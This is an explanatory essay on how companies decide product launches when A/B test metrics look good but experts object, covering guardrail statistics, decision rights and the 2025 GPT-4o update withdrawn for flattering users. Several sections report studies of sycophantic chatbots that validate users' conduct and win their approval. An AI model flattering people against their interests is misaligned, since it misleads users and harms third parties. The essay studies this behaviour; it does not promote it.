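# Who can stop a product launch when experts object and the metrics look good

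## Launch metrics, expert red flags and the power to stop a release

Companies that run online products use two kinds of evidence to decide whether to release a new version. The first is measurement, especially the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behavior with that of users who still have the old one. The second is the judgment of people who have tried the new version and know the product well, such as engineers, designers, editors or safety specialists.

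When launch metrics look good but experts object, somebody has to decide whether to release the product, and it is often unclear who. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 after good test results, even though some of its own testers were uneasy, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people. Social media companies, search engines, newsrooms and streaming services have had similar disputes.

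### How an update reaches users

Suppose a company, Acme, runs a chatbot and wants to make it warmer and better at remembering what users have told it. Acme and its numbers are invented, but the steps are real and mostly follow the process described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Engineers first create candidate versions by training an existing model further, rewarding the kinds of answers they want. At OpenAI, they often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single model. Acme's engineers produce four candidates and pick one. At this stage, the evidence consists of training records and rough scores, and hardly anyone outside the model team looks at it.

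Offline evaluations come next. They test the model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks before any user sees it. OpenAI's cover math, coding, chat and personality, among other things, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that reuses real conversations. Staff remove the old model's reply, have the candidate write a new one, and count how often the candidate misbehaves. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000. Acme's candidate scores slightly better than the current model on chat and the same on coding. Everyone involved in the launch can open the table of scores.

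Companies also have people try a new model before its release. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks", to catch faults that automated tests might miss. Some companies bring in customers too. Anthropic gave a few firms access to Claude Opus 4.6 days before the launch, and according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), testers at one of them, bolt.new, held back their early impressions so as not to bias each other. Testers' findings are mostly prose, such as notes, chat messages or a remark in a meeting. One of Acme's six testers writes that the new version agrees with her too readily, though she can't find a prompt that reliably shows it. Her note is a *qualitative red flag*, a warning based on a person's judgment of the product rather than an agreed measurement. The model team reads it, but nobody more senior will unless someone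 passes it on.

Some safety tests are *release gates*, which a change must pass before it reaches more users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, had to meet launch thresholds for child safety developed by expert teams, according to its model card. Specialists from outside the development team also attacked the model by hand, a practice called red teaming. Many other safety tests aren't gates. As of May 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and hallucination (confident falsehoods) served more to track progress. Acme's update passes every gate, but on a test that isn't a gate, its share of acceptable replies to users in distress falls from 94% to 91%. The safety team records the drop.

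Acme now runs a small A/B test, giving the updated model to 1% of users for two weeks before anyone has approved its release. Its *launch metric*, the number it expects the change to improve before release, is the share of users who come back the next day. Its *guardrail metric*, which the change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set margin, is the wait for a reply. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* gives the example of a redesigned "Recommended For You" section that might gain attention by taking it from "Best Sellers", so the team has to watch both. At Acme, the return rate rises by 0.8%, a statistically significant increase, and the wait doesn't change. Product managers and executives all see this result because it is on a dashboard they already check.

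Approval comes at the launch review. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", and separate expert reviews cover the applications that use the models. Acme's reviewers get a three-page summary from the product team. The return rate is on the first page, the distress test is in a table on the third, and the tester's warning appears as "some feedback on tone".

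After approval, Acme releases the update in stages, to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. *Ramping Experiment Exposure*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on online experiments, recommends such a ramp to control the unknown risks of a new feature. A ramp works less well when the early users are unlike the later ones. The operations team watches for crashes, and support staff read the complaints. If things go badly, the company can roll users back to the earlier version.

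Monitoring can reveal problems that every earlier step missed. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction four days after shipping it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a slower reversal. In March the company had lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning because tests showed much shorter waits with a small loss of intelligence. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users didn't change it, which might have looked like satisfaction on a dashboard. The complaints continued, and after about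 five weeks the company changed the default back.

### Who may object, who must be heard and who decides

Anyone at Acme can post an objection in the launch channel. The launch form can't go forward without the policy team's comments, but the head of product decides whether to launch.

People confuse these roles even when a company has written them down. In *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026) describe a consultancy that had for years used a chart marking who was "responsible" and who was "accountable" for each decision. When the researchers asked 30 of the firm's partners which of the two had the final say, the partners split evenly. People who are consulted can also feel that they share in the decision. Three Bain consultants describe in Forbes an Intel unit that gave its strategic-planning manager the final word on which products to develop and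 asked the product managers only for input. Some product managers kept second-guessing the planning manager's decisions until the unit's head reinforced the new roles.

Acme's policy team conducts an *advisory review*, in which the decision-maker must hear the team's conclusion but may reject it. The team recommends waiting a month, and the head of product launches anyway. A *veto* is the power to stop a release without having to persuade the people who want it. If Acme's head of child safety has a veto and refuses to sign off, the update is not released, even if everyone else thinks she is wrong.

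If the product team won't accept her refusal, it can take the dispute to the chief executive. This is *escalation*, which means passing an unresolved disagreement to a more senior person or body. If the chief executive then releases the update against her conclusion, that is an *override*. It is also an override when someone senior holds back a release that the reviewers had cleared.

Management writers often use "veto" for something weaker than the power to stop a launch. In *Who Has the D?*, Rogers and Blenko (2006) describe a scheme in which a few people, such as the heads of legal compliance, must agree to a proposal before it can go forward. They call this veto power, but a refusal only starts a negotiation. If that fails, either side can escalate to the person who holds the decision (the "D"), who has the authority to resolve any impasse. This veto gives its holder a delay and a hearing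 with the boss, which may be worth a lot, but it can't stop a release that the boss wants. So a company's announcement that its safety team can block a launch means little until readers know who can override the team.

### Formal and real authority

Even a clear organization chart can be a poor guide to who controls releases. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They explained the gap by differences in information. A superior who knows little about the options will usually do best to approve her subordinate's proposal, because anything she picked herself might be worse, so the subordinate has real authority over the decision.

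In their model, the superior learns what each option is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Learning takes effort on both sides. If she is informed, she picks her favorite option, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she approves his favorite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his choice serves her interests. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

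*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, that comes to 72% of the time, against 20% for the person who is formally in charge. Whatever makes it harder for her to inform herself moves control toward him. Aghion and Tirole single out overload, when she has too many subordinates to supervise, and urgency, when the product will soon be obsolete and each day of checking costs money.

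Acme's launch reviews show the difference between formal and real authority. The review chair can refuse any release, but she has never done so. She has eleven launches on Thursday's agenda, with twenty minutes for each, and what she knows about them comes from the teams that want to launch. Those teams therefore hold the real authority. One of Acme's senior testers also has real authority, though she isn't listed on the launch form. The head of product trusts her so much that he has held back three updates on her advice. Her authority depends on him staying in his job.

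Rank can also give someone real authority, even over a better-informed colleague. Greer and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that passed on a start-up later worth over a billion dollars. The associate who had studied the deal knew the most about it and wanted to invest, but a senior partner dominated the discussion and in effect made the decision. He relied on his general experience of the sector rather than the data the firm had collected.

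Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate can start a project without asking and the superior can stop it later, at some loss to herself. She will stop it only if she would lose more by letting it continue. A company that launches freely and relies on rollback is in a similar position. It will tolerate some faults after a launch that it would have refused to approve beforehand, because reversing a launch is expensive and embarrassing.

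### Three kinds of objection

Acme's update has drawn two objections so far. The first is the tester's unmeasured impression that the chatbot agrees too readily, and the second is a measured regression on a safety test, the drop from 94% to 91% on the distress test. A third objection is a matter of principle. The update greets returning users with "I missed you", and a member of the policy team thinks a program shouldn't claim feelings in order to bring people back. No measurement would settle her objection, because she would hold it even if every user loved the greeting.

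A tester's impression is hard to defend in a meeting. Aghion and Tirole would call it soft information, which the listener can't verify and so can treat only as a suggestion. Its influence depends on how far the decision-maker trusts the tester. Given time, she could test her impression by writing a few hundred prompts and counting how often the chatbot gives in to the user, but launch schedules seldom leave that time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals alone, even when the A/B results look good.

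Anyone with access can rerun the test that measured a regression, so the argument moves on to whether the drop matters. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than the model before it on one automated test of text safety. Google DeepMind had people review the flagged answers. They judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, and the company released the model. That judgment may well have been right, but it was made after the result was known, and a threshold fixed in advance would have left less room for it.

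More data doesn't help with the objection of principle. If "I missed you" brings people back, that is what the policy specialist is objecting to. Formal launch rules don't account for her objection. The rule in Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* recommends a release when enough of the metrics have acceptable results, and the company concedes that it doesn't suit decisions that rest partly on factors outside the experiment. Someone has to decide whether Acme is willing to use greetings like this at all. Acme could write that decision down beforehand as a rule, though people would still argue about which greetings it covers.

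In practice, people disguise objections based on expert judgment as objections based on metrics. Launch reviewers take numbers more seriously, so the policy specialist has good reason to look for a metric that the greeting makes worse. If she doesn't find one, her colleagues will probably conclude that she was wrong about the greeting, even though she has only learned that it doesn't hurt the metrics.

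## How A/B test results are turned into a launch decision

An A/B test measures several metrics, and usually some improve while others get worse. For example, more of Acme's users might come back the next day, but more might also complain. To decide whether to launch, a company can add its metrics up into one score or set a separate condition for each.

### A single score

In the opening chapter of *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend measuring an experiment's objective with a single score, the *overall evaluation criterion*, which ideally is a weighted combination of several metrics. The company must be able to measure it during the test, which may last only a week or two, and must believe that raising it leads to long-term success. Profit is a poor choice because a company can increase it for a while by raising prices and then lose customers.

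In 2012, a developer at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tried a longer headline for ads, an idea that had sat in the backlog for more than six months. Within hours, an alert went off because revenue was suspiciously high. The gain was real, at 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the US alone. Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as how many times each person uses the site, because judging changes on revenue alone could lead it to fill the page with ads. The new headlines hadn't significantly hurt those measures.

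The launch decision depends heavily on how each metric is weighted. Suppose Acme awards one point for each 1% rise in the return rate and subtracts two for each 1% rise in complaints. An update that raises returns by 0.8% and complaints by 0.3% scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so Acme ships it. If complaints had a weight of three, the update would score −0.1 and Acme would drop it. Anything left out of the formula has no effect on the score. Whoever chose the weight for complaints, perhaps a year earlier, decided how large a rise in complaints Acme would accept for a given rise in returns. Choosing the weight early helps because nobody knows yet whose project it will block.

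Spotify prefers to base launch decisions on separate conditions rather than a single criterion. Its statisticians argue that a single criterion takes long research and strong agreement within the company to develop, that a diverse business may need more than one, and that experimenters find complicated formulas hard to interpret.

### Spotify's four conditions

Spotify's rule is to ship a change if and only if:

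1. at least one launch metric is significantly better (Spotify calls these "success metrics");
2. every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior;
3. no launch, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse;
4. the experiment passes its own quality checks.

A *deterioration metric*, such as the share of users who have a crash, is one that the company watches only for damage. In one of Spotify's examples, the launch metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played. One quality check compares the sizes of the two groups of users with the planned split. Another tests whether the groups already differed before anyone saw the change.

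The rule uses three kinds of statistical test. Each starts from an assumption about the change's true effect, *δ*, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. For a metric where higher is better:

- A *superiority test* starts from *δ* ≤ 0. Rejecting this is evidence that the metric improved.
- A *non-inferiority test* starts from *δ* ≤ −*m*, where the margin *m* is the largest drop the company will tolerate. Rejecting this is evidence that any drop is smaller than *m*.
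- An *inferiority test* starts from *δ* ≥ 0. Rejecting this is evidence that the metric got worse.

The second test puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, who need enough data to rule out a harm larger than *m*. Simply finding no harm isn't enough. Spotify accepts a weaker standard for deterioration metrics because nobody has to choose a margin and the company still catches major regressions.

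A metric can be non-inferior and significantly worse at the same time. If the margin is 1% and the estimated drop is between 0.2% and 0.6%, the drop is statistically significant but within the margin. The third condition still blocks the launch. Spotify tests guardrails for both non-inferiority and significant worsening because experimenters choose their own margins, and some set them too large.

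### Why extra guardrails need extra users

The company can mistakenly ship a change that doesn't help (a false positive) or reject one that does (a false negative). It sets a maximum acceptable rate for each, *α* for false positives and *β* for false negatives, commonly 5% and 20%. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of the size it was designed for, so a false-negative rate of 20% means 80% power.

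With several launch metrics, a useless change has several chances to look good. According to Spotify's glossary, testing ten metrics at 5% each gives a roughly 40% chance of at least one false positive. The rule therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, testing each of the *S* launch metrics at *α*/*S*.

Guardrails don't need a Bonferroni correction, because each extra guardrail is another condition a launch must meet. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an experiment with two launch metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by two gives 2.5% for each launch metric. Dividing it by all twelve metrics would give about 0.4% and make real improvements much harder to detect.

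Schultzberg also argues that if a guardrail passes by mistake while a launch metric has truly improved, shipping was still correct. That seems wrong, since the company set up the guardrail to stop that kind of launch. But the rule works without this argument, because the guardrail's own test will pass a change that truly breaches the margin at most 5% of the time.

Guardrail tests need more power when a launch has to pass several of them. If ten independent guardrails have 80% power each, a harmless change passes all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Spotify therefore designs each superiority and non-inferiority test for a false-negative rate of *β*/(*G* + 1), where *G* is the number of guardrails and the 1 stands for the launch metrics as a group.

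The third and fourth conditions can also block a good change by mistake. Spotify gives them a total false-alarm rate, here called *γ*, and splits it equally among the *S* launch metrics, *G* guardrails, *D* additional deterioration metrics and *Q* quality checks. Each gets *γ*/(*S* + *G* + *D* + *Q*). The false-negative rate for designing the other tests then becomes

*β*′ = (*β* − *γ*) / ((1 − *γ*)(*G* + 1)).

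This works only if *γ* is smaller than *β*. Otherwise, false alarms alone could cause as many missed launches as *β* allows, no matter how many users the test had.

Spotify's statisticians simulated the rule with five launch metrics, five guardrails, two deterioration metrics and two quality checks. The simulated change improved every launch metric and harmed nothing, so the right decision was always to ship. When the metrics were independent, the change passed the rule 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them, above the 80% target. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, it passed the corrected rule 95% of the time, so a company with such metrics would be collecting more data than it needs. In May 2026, Spotify still described the rule as the one it uses.

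### A launch that narrowly fails

Suppose Acme tests its warmer chatbot again under Spotify's rule, with two launch metrics, three guardrails and one quality check. It sets *α* and *γ* at 5% and *β* at 20%. It tests each launch metric at 2.5% and each guardrail at 5%, and runs each inferiority test and the quality check at 0.05/6, or about 0.8%. It should design the launch and guardrail tests for a false-negative rate of (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.95 × 4), or about 4%, which means 96% power.

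Acme's analyst forgets that last correction. He plans for 80% power on subscription renewals, the guardrail that needs the most users. In the results below, the lower bound is the worst effect that is still plausible given the data, at that test's error rate.

| Metric | Role | Estimated change | Lower bound | Bound must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day return rate | Launch | +0.8% | +0.31% | 0% | Better |
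| Thumbs-up rate | Launch | +0.3% | −0.09% | 0% | Not shown to be better |
| Speed of reply | Guardrail | −0.1% | −0.43% | −1% | Passes |
| Coding tasks finished | Guardrail | +0.1% | −0.31% | −1% | Passes |
| Subscription renewals | Guardrail | −0.2% | −0.53% | −0.5% | Fails |

Only one launch metric has to improve, and one did, so the thumbs-up rate doesn't affect the decision. No metric is significantly worse, and the two groups are the right size. But the verdict is no, because Acme can't rule out a fall in renewals of more than 0.5%. The result misses that limit by 0.03 percentage points.

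Acme would have needed nearly twice as many users for 96% power. With that many users and the same estimate, the lower bound for renewals would have been −0.44% and the update would have passed, so it failed because of a planning mistake.

The product team will probably want to run the test for another week. That is safe only if the plan allowed for several looks at the data, because stopping a test as soon as the numbers turn good produces extra false positives. The team could also ask for a wider margin, but that defeats the purpose of setting one in advance. Or it could ask the head of product to launch anyway. He can do so whatever the test result, and Spotify calls the output of its rule a "shipping recommendation".

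### Other rules, other verdicts

Some companies' rules would treat Acme's renewals differently. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for Meta's "neutral" launches, which are meant to leave the main metrics unchanged, such as moves to new code or cheaper infrastructure. According to the paper, most experimentation platforms treat such a change as safe if its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, includes zero. This rewards bad experiments, because a noisier test has a wider interval and passes more easily.

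They suggest calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if there is any. For an estimate *m* with standard error *s*, it equals

*s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Above an upper threshold, the rule blocks the change. Between a lower threshold and the upper one, people review it, and below both it launches.

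Acme's estimate for renewals is −0.2%, with a standard error of 0.2%. There is an 84% chance that renewals fell, and if they did, the average fall is 0.26%, so the expected loss is about 0.22%. Alcain and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3% for review and 1% for a block, so by their numbers Acme could launch. They compare this with a rule that blocks any change with more than an 80% chance of harm, and that rule would stop Acme. (Meta chose these thresholds for its own metric, and Acme would have to choose others.)

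The researchers chose Meta's thresholds to reproduce 17 past decisions by an expert committee (14 approvals and 3 blocks), because nobody has an objective record of which neutral launches did harm. When they held out each case in turn, the rule agreed with all 14 approvals and 2 of the 3 blocks. Three blocks are very few to go on, and the test measures only how well the rule imitates the committee, which may have been wrong.

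*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a paper on minimum prices in online ad auctions, compares the estimated change in each guardrail directly with a tolerance. Acme's update would pass with a 0.2% drop in renewals if the tolerance were 0.5%. But passing only makes a policy eligible for deeper analysis, and the method ranks policies by a cautious lower bound on their gains.

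A company could choose among such rules by testing them on past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from Netflix, proposes estimating the total effect on the company's main business metric if it had decided all of those experiments by a given rule. By this measure, launching only when *p* < 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, is generally not the best rule, likely in part because it rejects many changes that probably help a little. The method judges rules only by the metric the company has named as its goal, so it can't show whether a rule would lead the company to launch changes that cause harms the metric doesn't measure.

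### Tiered guardrails for AI agents

*AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which AI agents propose changes to the recommendation algorithm, write the code and judge the A/B tests. Over three weeks, the system generated 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for full release.

The agents give each test a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To be kept, a change must improve its main metric by a statistically significant amount that also meets a set minimum, without unacceptable damage elsewhere. Severe damage to a guardrail metric blocks the change. Moderate damage sends it to human reviewers, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough. A few metrics are only for monitoring. The agents also calculate a composite score that weighs several business objectives, so one worsening guardrail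 doesn't automatically stop a change.

Under Spotify's rule, no gain in music listening can make up for a failed podcast guardrail, but at Kuaishou a large enough gain might. Lao and colleagues defend the tiers as a way to avoid rejecting good changes because of noise, which is a reasonable concern because statistical power falls quickly as guardrails are added. But someone then has to decide what counts as severe damage and how large a gain excuses moderate damage. Each business domain at Kuaishou has its own veto thresholds, and a domain trying to increase watch time has an obvious interest in lenient ones. The monitoring agent's instructions are stricter for experiments that cover both of Kuaishou's apps, where a guardrail violation on either app rules out a "keep".

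People still have to create each A/B test and give the agents explicit permission to extend new settings to more users. In a separate study of ranking models, five models had positive A/B results, but only two of them passed launch review. Lao and colleagues don't explain why the other three didn't pass, so it is unclear whether the reviewers had doubts that the metrics didn't capture.

In one case, a doubt about quality changed the product. An agent had proposed ranking videos higher if people shared, saved or replayed them, though people also do this with bait. The first version raised watch time by only 0.021%, and some other measures dipped, including use by people aged 18 to 30. The agents then added what they called a quality gate, along with other changes, and watch time rose by 0.071% while the user-experience guardrails stayed stable. But the gate only requires a minimum level of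 the same sharing, saving and replaying signal, so popular bait would pass it easily, and the published results include no measure of bait.

### Where an unmeasured objection can enter

The rules above use only estimates, standard errors, margins, weights and thresholds, so testers' objections don't affect the result. Acme's tester thinks the chatbot agrees too readily, but the table has no row for that opinion. Meta's rule and Kuaishou's guardrails send some changes to human reviewers, but only numerical results can trigger that review.

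She could ask for a guardrail on excessive agreement, but Acme would need a way to measure it, a margin and enough users. Spotify's statisticians report that experimenters hesitate to add some guardrails because the necessary sample is too large. They argue that if decision-makers use those metrics informally anyway, the company is just managing its risks badly, so it should move as much as possible into the experiment. That is good advice for anything a company can measure during a test, but it doesn't help with the policy specialist's objection to "I missed you", which a test can't measure.

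Without a metric for their objections, both women need someone who can set the test result aside. Spotify's statisticians say that in their experience decision-makers always use information from outside the test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu also want decisions to draw on many sources, such as surveys and maintenance costs, but their hierarchy of evidence puts expert opinion at the bottom, alongside anecdotes. That ranking makes sense for finding out whether a change raised the return rate, but the tester is warning about something the return rate may not capture.

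Acme's head of product can hold back an update that has met every condition. But he would have to justify that decision to a team with passing results, while nobody would ask him to justify a launch.

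## Why experts and A/B tests disagree, and how often each is wrong

Whether Acme's head of product should hold back an update that passed its tests depends on how often passing results are misleading and how often testers' worries are unfounded. Several experiments show how a test can mislead. Much less evidence exists about testers, and the best of it concerns people who overrule hiring tests and sales forecasts, which isn't quite what testers do.

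### Effects that take months to appear

A two-week test measures how people react to a change in its first two weeks. Google's search ads group had reason to worry about this because people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore all ads. Showing more ads could then raise revenue during the test and lower it afterwards.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to isolate what people have learned. The two groups see different ads throughout, so a difference in clicks reflects both what people have learned and the ads on the page, and the effect of learning is usually much smaller. They therefore showed one group the changed ads for about three months, then showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned.

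This design produces no result until the treatment ends. So the researchers added a second experiment in which they showed the changed ads each day to a new sample of people who normally saw the old ones. They could then compare each day's sample with people who had seen the changed ads for weeks. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click gradually moved toward a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

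Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited. A short A/B test might have supported adding ads. The researchers also built a model to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, but each data point took about three months to collect. Changes to the user interface were also much harder to predict than changes to the ads. Acme is changing a chatbot's personality, so it would probably have to build its own model from scratch.

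*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a similar problem at Bing. Less relevant search results make people search more and click on more ads, which raises Bing's share of searches and its revenue until people leave for another search engine. Bing's executives and analysts had to work out for themselves that more searching could be a bad sign, and they decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

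Companies can also keep a holdout group, a set of users who receive none of the experimental changes. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* (Collis) describes Facebook's holdout group as a way to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments over the longer term. But if the holdout group is better off after a year, the company still has to find out which launches caused the harm.

### Harms to a small group

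The average user can be better off while a few people are much worse off. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. People have these symptoms without any chatbot, so this isn't a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. But suppose an update raised the share to 0.10%. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a test needs roughly this many users in each group:

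*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level and the 0.84 is for 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.0007 and *p*₂ = 0.0010, the formula gives about 148,000 per group. The company would expect about 104 cases in the old-version group and 148 in the new-version group.

If Acme has five million users and puts 1% of them (50,000 people) in each group, it can expect 35 cases in one group and 50 in the other, and it will fail to detect the increase nearly two times out of three. Groups of that size may still be enough to measure the return rate, since every user either comes back or doesn't.

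OpenAI has plenty of users to test on, but it has difficulty recognizing the cases. At the time of its estimate it had about 800 million users a week, so 1% of them would be 8 million people, and a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean 240,000 more people a week with possible symptoms. OpenAI compares finding them to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a classifier caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, the share of users flagged would rise from 0.156% to 0.180%, and the A/B test would need about 457,000 people in each group, three times as many as before.

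### Harms that nobody records

All of this assumes the company is looking for the harm. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. So when its testers said the April update to GPT-4o felt off, a larger A/B test wouldn't have shown whether the update was distressing anyone. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs on new models.

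Some harms fall on people who aren't in the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that a test that randomizes users can't capture what a change does to advertisers. Tests of chatbots have the same limitation. If Acme's chatbot assures a man that he was right to skip his sister's wedding, he may come back the next day and give it a thumbs-up, but the test won't measure the effect on his sister because she isn't in either group.

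### Users who like what harms them

The data at least includes the man, but his ratings may favor the worse version. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

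People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Two further experiments with hypothetical conflicts found larger effects on judgment, and willingness to make amends was 21% and 28% lower.

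If Acme had A/B tested these two chatbots with thumbs-up and return rates as its launch metrics, the agreeable one would probably have won. But the other chatbot told people they were wrong, and people may simply dislike that. The researchers had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, and found less harm. They ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had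 one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who had a neutral conversation. So some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

The evidence that people prefer sycophancy is stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

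*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might disempower people in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment got more thumbs-up than the baseline. The paper suggests that ratings may capture only short-term preferences, or that people may really want to defer to an AI.

The second explanation should worry Acme's tester, because it means users might disagree with her even after thinking it over. She may just dislike a warm manner that other people find helpful. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes how little empirical work exists on the short-term and long-term consequences of sycophancy, though it doesn't argue that sycophancy is good. Acme can't settle the matter by counting thumbs-up, since it would expect many whether the chatbot was helping people or only flattering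 them.

### Most ideas fail when companies test them

Experts have a poor record of predicting which ideas will work. Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results. Across Microsoft, about a third of ideas prove effective, a third make no difference and a third do harm. Somebody had thought each of these ideas was worth building. One was a panel of Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, which cost more than $25 million to develop and produced almost no increase in engagement or revenue.

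Experts also overlook good ideas. Bing's longer ad headline needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but program managers had ranked it low among hundreds of proposals. Based on what the headline later earned, the delay cost Microsoft about $50 million.

This evidence doesn't show that experts' objections are worthless. Someone at Bing who predicted that every idea would fail would have been right at least 80% of the time without knowing anything about search. The failure rates show that enthusiasm for an idea is weak evidence for launching it, and many objections are directed at that enthusiasm.

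A low success rate is also a reason to doubt some of the winners. Suppose the ideas that don't work have no effect at all. At the usual 5% significance level, 2.5% of them will look like improvements by chance. If 10 of every 100 experiments come out positive and the tests have 80% power, about two of those ten are flukes. At Microsoft's higher success rate, one or two out of 33 would be flukes.

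If experts suspect that a test result is a fluke, the company can run the test again. In 2013, Bing tried slightly different colors for the text on its results page, and people found what they wanted more often and faster. Some people, including design experts, doubted that such a tiny change could matter. They were wrong: Microsoft repeated the experiment with 32 million users and got similar results, worth more than $10 million a year.

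More data helped less in an earlier dispute. In 2008, Microsoft tested opening Hotmail in a new tab when people clicked its link on the MSN home page. Among people who opened Hotmail, clicks on the home page rose by 8.9%, which is enormous for a change of this kind. The idea was controversial because few sites opened links in new tabs, so Microsoft released it only in the UK until a second test in 2010, with three times as many users, gave similar results in the US. Kohavi and Thomke count this among Microsoft's best ways of increasing engagement. But the new tab leaves the MSN page open behind it, so people might well click on that page more even if they found the tabs annoying, and repeating the test with more users couldn't rule that out.

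### What happens when people overrule a test

Hiring offers a rough comparison for how often reviewers are right when they reject a good A/B test result. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the grade but could hire whomever they liked.

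Workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the test, which mattered because turnover was one of these firms' main problems. Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each of 445 managers made an exception by hiring a lower-graded applicant while a higher-graded one went unhired, and adjusted for the applicants each manager had to choose from. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

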